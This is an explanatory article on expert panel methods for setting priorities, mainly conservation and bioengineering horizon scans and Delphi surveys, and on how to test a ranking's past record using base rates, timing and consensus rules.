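# Expert panel methods for setting priorities in emerging technology policy, and their track record

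## What expert prioritization is and how a ranking can be tested

Expert prioritization is a structured procedure in which chosen experts rank a set of items by stated criteria. The items can be technologies, risks, research areas or interventions. An intervention is an action that has a cost and aims to reduce a risk or bring a benefit, such as a vaccine programme or a safety standard. Governments, research funders and scientific bodies run these exercises before deciding where attention and money should go first.

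The usual reason to set priorities is that there isn't enough money to fund every candidate. *Approaches to prioritising primary health research* (Fadlallah, Daher and colleagues) reviews 25 approaches to ranking health research and cites hydroxychloroquine as a case of misdirected effort, because research teams kept studying it as a COVID-19 treatment after earlier work had found it ineffective and potentially harmful. Another reason is to avoid delay. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) cites a European review of asbestos, sulphur dioxide and similar hazards, which caused avoidable harm because action came so long after the source was discovered. An open procedure may also make the result easier to defend. *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)* (Tong, Synnot and colleagues,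 2019) holds that transparency strengthens the legitimacy of the priorities.

None of this guarantees that anyone uses the list. Keenan (2003), in *Identifying emerging generic technologies at the national level*, points out that national foresight programmes are popular largely because they promise to pick out technologies for funding. In the British programme he studied, however, policy makers and funders mostly ignored the chosen themes.

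### The steps that the methods share

Most exercises go through the same steps, though under different names. Someone first states the decision that the ranking should inform, including who will use the ranking, over what period and with what money. *A checklist for health research priority setting*, by Viergever, Olifson and colleagues, adds that organisers should settle their values at this point, such as whether they want the most health per dollar or the fairest distribution of health.

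Next the organisers collect items, usually by asking far more people than will sit on the panel. For one list of global conservation questions, 761 people helped produce 2,291 candidates, which a workshop cut to 100. Sutherland and colleagues noticed that groups tend to merge and broaden questions because broad questions win more votes, even though these are less useful to researchers and policy makers.

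The experts and the criteria are chosen before any scoring. Organisers mostly pick experts by hand to cover different fields and institutions, and Sutherland and colleagues put the comfortable upper limit for a workshop at about 40 people. Researchers are included most often. Of the 22 approaches in the Fadlallah review that involve outside parties, 17 include researchers and only 10 include governments or policy makers. The criteria commonly cover benefit, feasibility and cost.

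Elicitation means getting numerical or graded judgements from the experts. They may score items individually, discuss them to reach a consensus, or do both in turn. Viergever and colleagues write that consensus tends to make the result more acceptable, while individual scoring keeps a few loud participants from dominating.

An aggregation rule then combines the experts' judgements, and the choice of rule can decide the order. Suppose five experts score two risks from 1 to 10. Risk P gets 2, 2, 2, 9 and 10, and risk Q gets 4 from everyone. The mean puts P first (5 against 4), and the median puts Q first (4 against 2). Neither result is a mistake. The two alarmed experts' scores raise P's mean but not its median, so using the median helps if those experts are wrong but is a serious fault if they know something the others don't. Some panels instead use performance weighting, which gives more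 weight to experts who were more accurate on questions with known answers.

The last step is to publish the results, ideally with an account of who chose the items and how. Of the 25 approaches that Fadlallah and colleagues reviewed, 16 cover how to spread and apply the results, and only 10 propose monitoring or evaluation afterwards. Eight produce unranked lists.

### Four families of method

In a horizon scan, a panel searches for little-known issues that may become important, then scores them to make a short list. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 26 started with 96 issues, discussed 35 and published 15.

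A Delphi survey is an anonymous questionnaire that organisers repeat in rounds, showing each participant the group's earlier answers. It typically produces a forecast with dates, such as the year by which experts expect a technology to be in use. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with military clients, developed the method, and Japan was the first country to run national Delphi surveys regularly, according to Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024), *Foresight*.

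In a cost-benefit panel, economists estimate each intervention's benefit-cost ratio (the present value of its benefits divided by the present value of its costs), and the panel uses these estimates to rank the interventions as investments. The best-known example is the Copenhagen Consensus.

In assessments modeled on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), large author teams review the published research and grade how well the evidence supports each finding. They do not produce a ranking, so governments have to set the priorities themselves.

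### Likely, important, worth acting on

Forecasting an event, rating its importance and rating possible responses to it are separate judgements, and a single "priority" score combines them. In the invented figures below, the three risks rank in a different order for each judgement.

| Risk | Chance within ten years | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Expected loss that a $100 million programme removes | Benefit-cost ratio |
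|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $10 billion | $6 billion | $0.3 billion | 3 |
| B | 10% | $200 billion | $20 billion | $0.2 billion | 2 |
| C | 20% | $40 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | 20 |

Of three risks, A may be the most likely, B the most severe, and C the one where the next $100 million would do the most good. An expert who ranks B as the top priority may be right about its severity but wrong about where the money should go.

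The three judgements also need different kinds of evidence. A forecast can be checked against events. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten should happen. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Importance depends partly on values, so two people can agree on every fact about a risk and still rate it differently. A judgement about an intervention also requires an estimate of what would happen without it.

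Some organisers keep the questions separate. Participants in a British horizon scan scored each issue separately for how imminent it was, how large its effect might be, how novel it was, and whether it belonged on the final list. Viergever and colleagues warn that methods for ranking health research and methods for ranking health interventions are not interchangeable. A disease can be an excellent target for research precisely because it is a poor target for treatment now.

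### What a past ranking can be tested on

The most common test is the realization rate, the share of forecast developments that reviewers later judge to have happened, fully or in part. Rich Albright had eight reviewers grade 100 technology forecasts from 1967, and they judged that fewer than half had come about by the end of the century. A blogger at Andy Hinesight graded the same forecasts again and got a similar result. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes a compilation in which the rate ranged from 18% for housing technologies to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45%. These percentages can't establish whether such forecasts do "much better than chance", as the textbook concludes, because nobody knows what rate chance would produce.

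Timing is a harder test. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines technology forecasting to include the date of an invention and its rate of diffusion as well as the invention itself. A funder who builds a programme around a technology expected in 2010 gains little if it arrives in 2025. Reviewers who count late arrivals as successes should at least report the error in years.

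Neither test checks the order of the list. To check it, reviewers have to judge whether the higher-ranked items mattered more than the lower-ranked ones, preferably without knowing the original ranks. Ten ranked items make 45 pairs, and a random ranking would put half of them in the right order on average. The test is impossible where organisers published an unordered list.

The remaining question, which has the least evidence, is what the panel left off. Reviewers can return to a published list after a decade, as Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) did in *Ten years on* with their first global horizon scan. But reviewers can examine the rejected items only if somebody kept them.

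### Why a high hit rate proves little

Suppose a panel considers 100 issues and publishes ten, and ten years later reviewers decide that eight of the ten mattered. To tell whether the panel chose well, the reviewers also need to grade the other ninety. If about 80% of those mattered too, the panel did no better than picking at random.

| | Mattered | Did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
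| Not listed | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The base rate is how often something happens in general, and a forecast must beat it to show skill. Here 80 of the 100 candidates mattered, so ten picked at random would also have scored 80% on average. If the second row were 4 and 86 instead, the panel's hit rate would still be 80%, but the base rate would be only 12%. The panel would then have done nearly seven times better than random selection, though it would have missed four of the twelve issues that mattered. Nobody can tell these two panels apart without a record of the rejected items.

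The first panel is plausible, because nearly all items will matter to some degree if they are broad enough ("new sensors will change farming"). Even in a complete record, an issue that nobody suggested appears in neither row.

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the United States issued twice-daily forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. A critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research body CAWCR, lists 28 tornadoes forecast correctly, 23 missed, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado.

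Finley did have some skill. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated that random forecasts with the same number of tornado warnings would have caught about two tornadoes, while Finley caught 28. If Finley had tossed a coin to decide whether to withdraw each warning, he would have caught only 14, yet on Stephenson's figures the share of correct forecasts would have risen to 97.4%. That share is therefore a bad measure for forecasts of rare events.

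Stephenson separates skill from value as well. Skill is the association between forecasts and events, while value depends on what the user stands to lose. For a catastrophe, a miss usually costs far more than a false alarm, so a panel that lists many dangers that never arrive may still serve its users well. (Meteorologists, confusingly, use "hit rate" for the share of actual tornadoes that the forecaster caught, 28 of 51 in Finley's case, and not for the share of warnings that came true.)

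### When the ranking changes the outcome

Unlike a tornado forecast, a panel's forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because health ministries and research councils may act on it. A warning that people heed may then look false afterwards. The economist Alex Tabarrok describes this problem in *The Prophet’s Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025): the more people believe the prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets later. His example is a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never came. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut ozone-depleting chemicals, helped prevent it.

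Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) formalize the problem in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They call a forecast F of an outcome Y correct if F = P(Y | do(F)), the distribution of outcomes that results from issuing F. Sometimes no correct forecast exists. In their simplified COVID-19 example, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so no forecast can be correct.

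The remedy is to make the forecast conditional, for example by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions are correct, and they stay correct when policy makers react, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through distancing. The IPCC similarly projects temperatures for each of several emission scenarios. However, observed outcomes can only be used to check the prediction for the option people took, not the prediction for the alternative.

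Funding works in the opposite direction, because it can help make a ranking come true. Suppose a panel ranks a technology first, a government funds it, researchers follow the grants, and the technology arrives roughly on schedule. The panel may have recognized a promising technology, or its ranking may have caused the success. If the same money would have brought the seventh-ranked technology to market just as fast, the panel showed influence but no foresight. Prediction markets have the same problem. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) states that separating a forecast's error from its effect on events requires a counterfactual that observational data do not contain.

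A reviewer can still narrow down the possible explanations by finding out who acted on the list. Viergever and colleagues recommend checking afterwards which research was done and which priorities got funding. Lists that everyone ignored make the cleanest tests of foresight, because they could not have influenced the outcome. Some organisers would reject or play down a test of foresight. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports that the team behind the annual conservation scans, looking back over ten years, said the scans' value lies less in prediction than in preparedness. Preparedness is a reasonable aim, but showing that a list achieved it takes evidence that somebody prepared earlier because of the list.

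### Deep uncertainty and tail risk

Deep uncertainty and tail risks weaken all of these tests. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, on how things work, or on the value of the outcomes. A tail risk is an unlikely outcome with a very large loss. The two often occur together, but casinos and insurers face tail risks whose odds they know quite well.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 a year and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. A decade without the catastrophe is about 90% likely under the first estimate and 99.9% likely under the second, so it would provide almost no evidence about which is right. But the choice of estimate can change the ranking. If the catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in losses, the expected loss is $100 billion a year under the first estimate and $1 billion under the second. A panel comparing it with floods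 that cost $20 billion a year would rank it above floods using the first estimate and below them using the second.

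## Finding candidates: horizon scanning and how its past lists turned out

A panel can rank only the items on its list, and horizon scanning is a way to find little-known issues to include. One well-documented example is the annual conservation scan that the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland has led since 2009.

The conservation horizon scans began after conservationists failed to anticipate the rise of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme, and the European Union followed with similar policies, before conservationists had discussed how the new crops might affect the environment. Sutherland and Ockendon, in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, think conservationists might have foreseen the problem if they had been looking for it. By the tenth scan the exercise had a budget of £9,000 a year, which presumably leaves out the participants' working time.

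### From 96 suggestions to 15 issues

The scan is a modified Delphi survey, in which participants score issues privately, discuss them, then score them privately again. Sutherland and colleagues report that the 26 participants in the 2026 edition each brought two to five issues, preferably little-known ones, that might affect conservation within five to ten years. They drew these from their own research and from consulting about 700 people in total, in person, by email and on social media. The consultation was broad but skewed towards Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, since the organisers claim only that more than 10% of those consulted came from elsewhere.

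This produced 96 issues. The organisers ruled out six about current shifts in funding and merged duplicates, which left 88. Each participant then scored all 88 alone and in confidence, from 1 to 1000, for novelty and potential impact combined. Because people tire when scoring that many issues and may treat later ones differently, the organisers prepared the list in three orders and assigned them at random, so that the same issues did not always come last.

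The organisers converted each person's scores into ranks from 1 to 88. In an average of raw scores, a participant who used the whole scale would influence the order far more than one who stayed between 400 and 600. Ranking removes this difference but loses some information, because an issue scored 1000 and a runner-up scored 500 become first and second.

Three of the leading issues then failed the test for familiarity because more than 55% of the participants had already heard of them. The organisers also replaced one issue that raised ethical concerns and another that an earlier scan had covered. Participants could argue for keeping a well-known or low-ranked issue if they thought it significant enough, and they kept one this way. That left 35 issues for a workshop in September 2025.

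Before the workshop, each participant researched four or five issues proposed by others, so an issue's sponsor was never the only person who had looked into it. The group discussed the issues one at a time, and everyone scored each issue privately straight after its discussion. The organisers revealed the ranks only at the end, which made it harder to score tactically to help a favourite. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the list. The published procedure doesn't bar sponsors from scoring their own issues, but one vote in 26 rarely changes a median. The first scan had used the mean, and Sutherland and Ockendon describe the switch to the median as a measure against bias.

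The 2026 organisers also faced a new problem when they noticed, while preparing for the workshop, that two of the submissions were written with generative AI. They kept both but examined them more strictly than the rest, and neither reached the final 15. We can conclude little from this about the quality of AI-written suggestions, because there were only two and the extra scrutiny may have counted against them.

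### Why the list is not a ranking of importance

The first scan scored issues on novelty as well as importance. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, Sutherland, Clout and colleagues asked participants to score issues from 1 to 10, where 10 meant poorly known and potentially important. A score of 1 meant either well known, or poorly known but fairly unimportant, so deforestation would have scored as low as a trivial issue. They chose not to rank the 15 issues they published.

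In the 2026 scan, the panel left record government cuts to science funding, including conservation research, off its list because the cuts were already happening and widely discussed. It did list chemicals that change when plants flower. A minister who read the list as the 15 biggest threats to wildlife would be badly misled. It is better suited to deciding what to read up on or where to fund a small early study.

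If a panel picks issues early enough to be useful, some should come to nothing, as Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues say they expect in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*. If every issue on a list matured, the panel may have picked them too late. There is some sign that the scans are drifting in that direction. The organisers accept familiar subjects if something about them has changed sharply, and they write that many of the 2025 issues were already emerging. One was the Thwaites glacier in Antarctica, which scientists had long watched but which new research showed was melting faster than they had thought. Such issues deserve attention, but they are more likely to mature, so including more of them would raise the success rate in 2035 without any gain in foresight.

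### The first scan after ten years

Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the first scan by tracing its 15 issues through scientific literature and news media. Five appeared to have drawn widespread attention and had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

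Of the 15 issues, 11 (73%) became at least moderately important. That looks like a good record for issues the panel chose partly for being obscure. Some of the picks are impressive, such as microplastics, which few people outside marine science talked about in 2009.

There are reasons to discount the figure, though. Eight of the nine people who wrote the review had also been on the original panel, so they were largely assessing their own work. "Salience and effects" also combines two different things, since an issue can get wide press coverage before it has any effect on wildlife. The scan had listed synthetic meat because it might reduce demand for farmland and pressure on fish stocks. By 2019 it had attracted plenty of press, but no country approved its sale until Singapore did in late 2020.

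Sutherland and Ockendon's account for a wider audience is more positive than the review. They write that almost all the 2009 issues have grown in importance, and name changes in denitrifying bacteria (microbes that remove nitrogen from coastal waters) as an exception. The review rates four of the 15 issues as low or nothing.

The review also looked at what 12 conservation organisations had done. Sutherland and colleagues report that awareness and involvement rose for most issues, but the share of organisations working on an issue went up for nine of them and down for six. This is mixed evidence for the claim that scans improve preparedness, and even the nine increases might have happened without a list. More reassuringly, participants' expertise had little relationship to the issues they chose across ten years of scans, so panels do not seem to use the lists to promote their own specialities.

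### Later look-backs cover only some of the issues

Each new edition now briefly reviews the list from ten years earlier. The 2026 edition covers six of the 15 issues in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016*, by Sutherland, Broad and colleagues. One of them was artificial superintelligence, an unusual choice for conservationists at the time.

Sutherland and colleagues single out AI as an issue that has developed rapidly, noting that conservationists now use it to identify species, process images and sound recordings, and make maps. Three of the new issues also build on AI: small models that run on cheap field sensors without an internet connection, chips that compute with light, and digital twins (computer simulations of real systems such as cities or the climate).

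But superintelligence normally means a system that far outperforms humans at nearly everything, and software that recognises birdsong is not evidence for or against that. The 2016 panel deserves credit for noticing early that AI would matter to conservation, but whether the item it listed came true depends on how loosely the item is read.

Another of the six shows how a warning that people act on can later look like a false alarm. The 2016 panel worried that melting sea ice would open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans such fishing for at least 16 years, and its parties include Russia, China, the United States and the European Union. The organisers don't take credit for the agreement, and they write that nobody can determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it.

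The nine issues the organisers leave out include managed bees that carry biological control agents, the building of artificial islands, and electric pulse trawling, which is fishing with electric currents. Sutherland, Broad and colleagues noted in *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019* that the European Parliament voted in January 2018 to ban pulse trawling. That outcome would have been easy to report, so not every omission is embarrassing. Still, a success rate cannot be calculated from six issues that the organisers picked themselves.

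The look-back published a year earlier, in the 2025 edition, is even less useful because it leaves out misses by design. Sutherland and colleagues say it summarises the 2015 issues they had correctly identified as increasing in impact.

Their most quotable success is also doubtful. They report that in 2015 people thought 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020, and that electric cars made up about 5% of sales in 2020. But the forecast was about all cars on the road, most of which were several years old in 2020, so electric cars could easily have reached 5% of new sales while remaining below 2% of the fleet. These figures therefore don't show whether adoption beat the forecast or fell short of it.

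### The same method applied to biological engineering

Researchers at Cambridge have also applied the procedure used in the conservation scans to biological engineering. For *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), Wintle, Boehm and colleagues gathered 70 issues from 27 participants in Britain and the United States, discussed 34 of them and published 20.

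The organisers took particular care over how broad an issue should be, because broad topics tend to score too well. They sent round one example written at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research", meaning research that people can use for good or harm, was too broad, and a single American symposium on one kind of dual-use research was too narrow. Changes to the rules for experiments that give microbes new abilities were about right. By that standard, "artificial superintelligence" would have been too broad for the conservation list, which is one reason it is hard to grade now.

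They also handled differences in scoring habits in another way. Instead of converting scores to ranks, they computed a Z score for each one:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the score a participant gave an issue, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all that participant's scores. Suppose two people both average 500. If one has a standard deviation of 50 and gives an issue 600, and the other has a standard deviation of 200 and gives it 900, both scores become z = 2. Unlike ranks, Z scores preserve the distance between a participant's first and second choices. The top 20 issues had such close scores that the organisers published them unranked, grouped by when they expected them to become relevant: within five years, in five to ten years, or later.

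Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise three years later with 38 people from 13 countries. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* also briefly revisited four of the 2017 issues. Three of these came from the group expected within five years, and there had been developments in all three. The researcher He Jiankui had announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. American military funding of the field had stayed substantial. In a 2018 study, researchers had raised the efficiency of photosynthesis by 17%, which increased plant mass by about 20% in field conditions.

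On the remaining issue, the 2017 panel chose the right subject but got the date badly wrong. It had placed platform technologies for emerging pandemics, which developers can adapt quickly to a new disease, more than ten years away. COVID-19 arrived about three years after the workshop, and many of the candidate vaccines came from platforms that developers had built for other diseases. A funder who trusted the panel's date would have given this issue low priority. Kemp and colleagues do not grade the other 16 issues.

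The two lists differ substantially, though some subjects recur in a new form, such as gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), vaccines grown in plants and replacement organs. According to Kemp and colleagues, the likely reasons for the differences are that the 2020 scan defined the field more widely, half of its participants were new, and the science had moved on. If the science explains the differences, the method is picking up new developments, but if the new participants do, the list depends heavily on who is on the panel. To separate these two explanations, organisers would have to run two independent panels in the same year with the same brief and compare their lists.

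The 2020 list includes AI as a means of advancing biology. The panel expected designing proteins for a chosen function to become relevant within five years, partly because machine learning was getting much better at predicting protein structure. The pick was timely, as the article came out in May 2020 and that November DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments do. In both fields, though, the panels judged AI by its effect on their own subject, so their lists don't show how AI issues rank against each other.

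### Nobody seems to have followed the rejected issues

The first conservation scan's 73% success rate has no base rate to compare it with. The panel discussed 41 issues and left out 26. If 19 of those 26 also became at least moderately important, the final round of scoring added nothing, and if only five did, the panel chose very well. No known study has followed up the rejected issues from any of these scans, so it is unclear which is closer to the truth.

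| Scan | Issues scored | Issues discussed | Issues published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation, for 2010 | 61 | 41 | 15 |
| Biological engineering, 2017 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| Bioengineering, 2020 | 83 | 41 | 20 |
| Conservation, for 2026 | 88 | 35 | 15 |

Future reviews could be improved with little effort by comparing the listed issues with the 20 that reached the 2026 workshop but missed the list. Those 20 make a natural control group because the same people thought them worth discussing in the same year. If the organisers publish or archive all 35 issues, reviewers in 2035 could grade them without knowing which ones made the final list. The reviewers should leave out issues that the panel dropped for being too well known, since nobody had judged those unimportant. The 2026 article reports how many issues were dropped at each stage but does not list them.

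Health researchers have a similar gap. In England, scanners notify the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, about promising new ones. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) traced what became of the topics notified between April 2017 and October 2021. This is a better endpoint than news coverage, because NICE makes a formal recommendation. But the sample includes only notified topics, so it can't reveal good treatments that the scanners passed over. According to *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, also on health, there is no standard guidance on reporting how a scan finds, selects and prioritises its issues, so organisers have little reason to keep a record of those they reject.

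### Checking a list of research questions

Two other studies test expert lists by different means. One examines the 100 priority questions for global conservation, which a workshop selected from 2,291 candidates. This list is not strictly a horizon scan, since well-known questions could qualify. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of methods for anticipating biological invasions, argues that researchers often blur this distinction and that surveys of priority issues are not in themselves horizon scanning.

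In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018) used a questionnaire to measure how much people thought an answer to each question would help conservation. They estimated research effort by counting the review articles that addressed each question. Some questions that people rated highly had few reviews. Most of these questions concerned the management of fresh water, the influence of social structures on how people treat the environment, or the effects of conservation interventions.

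This check on uptake helps funders identify neglected work, but it can't establish whether the original panel chose well. The relevance ratings are opinions from a decade later. Review articles are also a rough measure of effort, since a field can produce many experiments before anyone summarises them. The check also can't show whether the well-studied questions got attention because they were on the list. That would require review counts for a sample of the 2,191 questions that the workshop dropped.

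### Asking the Japanese public

The other study is unusual because it compares horizon scanning with other methods. In *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, Washida and Yahata (2020) showed 20 old scenarios of the future to members of the Japanese public in May 2019 and asked whether each had come true. They obtained 262 valid responses from 1,135 people. Fourteen scenarios came from horizon scanning. Eight of these were written in 2006 for a government research agency, and six were written by business students in 2012. The other six scenarios came from a 2007 government technology roadmap and a 2014 report on health care by the consultancy Deloitte.

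On average, 40.3% of respondents agreed that the 2006 horizon-scanning scenarios had proved accurate, and 42.7% agreed about the students' scenarios. The figures were 24.9% for the roadmap and 30.8% for Deloitte. Washida and Yahata conclude that horizon scanning has higher predictive value, and the difference was statistically significant in their test.

The comparison is too uneven to support that. Washida had helped write the 2006 scenarios, and the students were at his own university. The roadmap scenarios described Japan around 2025, so the respondents were judging them about six years early. The researchers used only three roadmap scenarios from a much larger set, after excluding most of it as too futuristic or otherwise unsuitable.

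The wording of the scenarios matters even more. In one of the scanned scenarios, incomes would become more unequal and the old and the young would hold different values. In one of the roadmap scenarios, robots would line Tokyo and Osaka with skyscrapers more than 1,000 metres high. The first would sound truer than the second whatever method produced them. A significance test can't rule out this explanation, because it can show only that respondents rated these particular scenarios differently. The public's impression of whether society has become more polarised is also weak evidence of whether it has.

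Washida and Yahata also report that in 2014 one of them collected news items about infected mosquitoes, syphilis, drug use in Europe, tuberculosis in Japanese slums and China's growing power. He concluded that a pandemic was a serious danger and that China's bid for world leadership would soon face a test. They present this as clear foresight of COVID-19. However, disease outbreaks and the rise of China were both safe predictions in 2014, and the paper doesn't say how many other warnings he took from the same database that year.

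## Collecting judgements in rounds: how a Delphi survey works

The private scoring rounds in the horizon scans come from the Delphi survey. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced its repeated rounds and feedback in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, where researchers had been working on statistical ways to combine experts' forecasts. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer described the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

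*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three faults of committees that the method was meant to correct. The person who talks most sways the group, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion serves members' own interests instead of solving the problem. Members also feel pressure to conform. Delphi organisers therefore keep answers anonymous, pass on only a summary between rounds, and take a statistic such as the median of the final answers as the group's view. The survey can produce a result without agreement, although many later users have made agreement the goal.

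### Running a survey

Organisers first write the items, and the most damaging mistake at this stage is vague wording. If an item reads "widespread use of household robots", one expert may picture a vacuum cleaner and another a machine that cooks dinner, and the dates they forecast will differ because they are answering different questions. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, pass on advice to keep items to 25 words and to randomise their order.

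The experts can also supply the items. For its *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science recruited 60 experts, about 15 for each of four national goals, such as a sustainable environment. The experts listed the technical capabilities each goal required, and the project team merged their suggestions into a list of 10 to 20 for each goal.

Panels usually have a few dozen members at most, and organisers choose them for their knowledge, so "80% of the panel" doesn't mean 80% of the profession. Panels drawn from several fields agree on fewer items than panels drawn from one. If one field supplies most of the members, its view will dominate the median.

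In the first round, participants answer alone. The organisers then send back the median and the quartiles (the limits of the middle half of the answers), often with reasons from people whose answers fell outside that range. Participants answer again, and some change their minds. The organisers have a lot of influence because they edit these reasons. In 62% of the 287 health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the researchers didn't report how they analysed the open-ended replies.

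Some experts also drop out between rounds. In *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, 16 experts answered the first round, 11 the second and 12 the third. Dropout can raise the level of agreement even if nobody changes an answer. If 10 of 16 experts support an item, support is 63%. It rises to 83% if four of the six opponents leave.

Organisers end a Delphi survey after a preset number of rounds, when the panel reaches consensus, or when answers stop changing, according to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*. The last rule is the safest because it allows a survey to end with the panel still divided, as long as its answers are stable. Stopping at the first sign of consensus favours agreement that may not last.

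The British project instead ended with workshops. Its experts first scored each capability from 1 to 5, then met to discuss and rescore the ten they had disagreed on most. This focuses their time on the most contested capabilities, but it gives up some of the anonymity that protected the earlier scores.

### What counts as agreement

*Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 Delphi studies and found that 98 claimed to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. The usual measure is the share of participants who choose the top of the scale, such as 4 or 5 out of 5, with a cut-off between 70% and 85%. But according to *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, one review counted 11 statistical definitions of consensus and another found cut-offs from 20% to 100%.

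Some organisers also limit how many participants can oppose an item. *Acute otitis externa*, a project on a common ear infection, required at least 70% of participants to rate an item 7 to 9 out of 9 and fewer than 15% to rate it 1 to 3. The invented ratings below, from ten experts on a five-point scale, show how much the choice of rule matters. The last column adapts the ear-infection rule to five points.

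| Item | Ratings | Mean | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 1 or 2 | 70% rule | 80% rule | 85% rule | 70%, with under 15% opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 5 5 5 4 4 4 4 4 2 | 4.2 | 90% | 10% | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| B | 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 1 1 | 4.2 | 80% | 20% | Agreed | Agreed | No | No |
| C | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 3 3 3 | 3.7 | 70% | 0% | Agreed | No | No | Agreed |
| D | 5 5 5 5 5 5 3 3 3 3 | 4.2 | 60% | 0% | No | No | No | No |

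Three items pass one rule, and only one passes another. Item C has the lowest mean but passes two rules, while D passes none. An organiser who picked the rule after seeing the ratings could get almost any of these lists, so organisers should fix the rule in advance.

The length of the rating scale also affects how much consensus a Delphi survey finds. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, compared scales of three, five and nine points using the same 75% cut-off for consensus. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the scales differed in how many points counted as agreement.

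Organisers also differ on what happens to items that fall short of consensus. *A study protocol for international consensus guidelines on music therapy* keeps items with at least 80% agreement, sends those with 60% to 79% to another round, and drops the rest. That may suit a clinical guideline, but it is a bad way to rank risks. If four experts out of ten rate a risk 5 and six rate it 2, the rule discards it, and policy makers never learn that a large minority considered it serious. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* instead sets out a plan to report such items as areas of divergence.

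### Tests on questions with known answers

In 1968 Dalkey and colleagues at RAND tested the method on paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers asked questions whose answers they could look up but the students were unlikely to know, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965.

An initial experiment compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion, using ten graduate students in two groups of five. Each group answered 10 of 20 questions by discussion and the other 10 by questionnaire. The questionnaire answer was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answer on 7. This is weak evidence, because a fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 20 tosses about 13% of the time.

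The evidence on repetition is stronger. Across 220 questions, the group median became more accurate in the second round on 89, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Each of the 11 groups had at least as many medians improve as worsen. But Dalkey notes that accuracy improved much less than agreement did.

A 1966 experiment by Robert Campbell appeared to give Delphi stronger support. Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indicators more accurately than groups that worked as they liked, and two less accurately. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critical report that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) objected that the comparison groups had no leader and had to follow a rigid timetable. Campbell also didn't check whether extending the past trend would have been more accurate than either kind of group.

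*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) found that in 12 studies Delphi groups outperformed the simple average of estimates from people who never interacted, with two losses and two ties. Delphi groups also outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, with one loss and two ties. There was no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured methods. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method. The results support using Delphi over an unstructured meeting, but they don't establish that a panel can predict when a technology will arrive 20 years ahead.

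### Averaging, repetition and reasons

Part of the gain comes simply from taking the median, which doesn't require a Delphi survey. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. If the truth lies above the median, every answer at or below the median is at least as far from the truth, and if it lies below, the same is true of every answer at or above the median. In the RAND data, the average error of the median kept falling as groups grew to 29 people.

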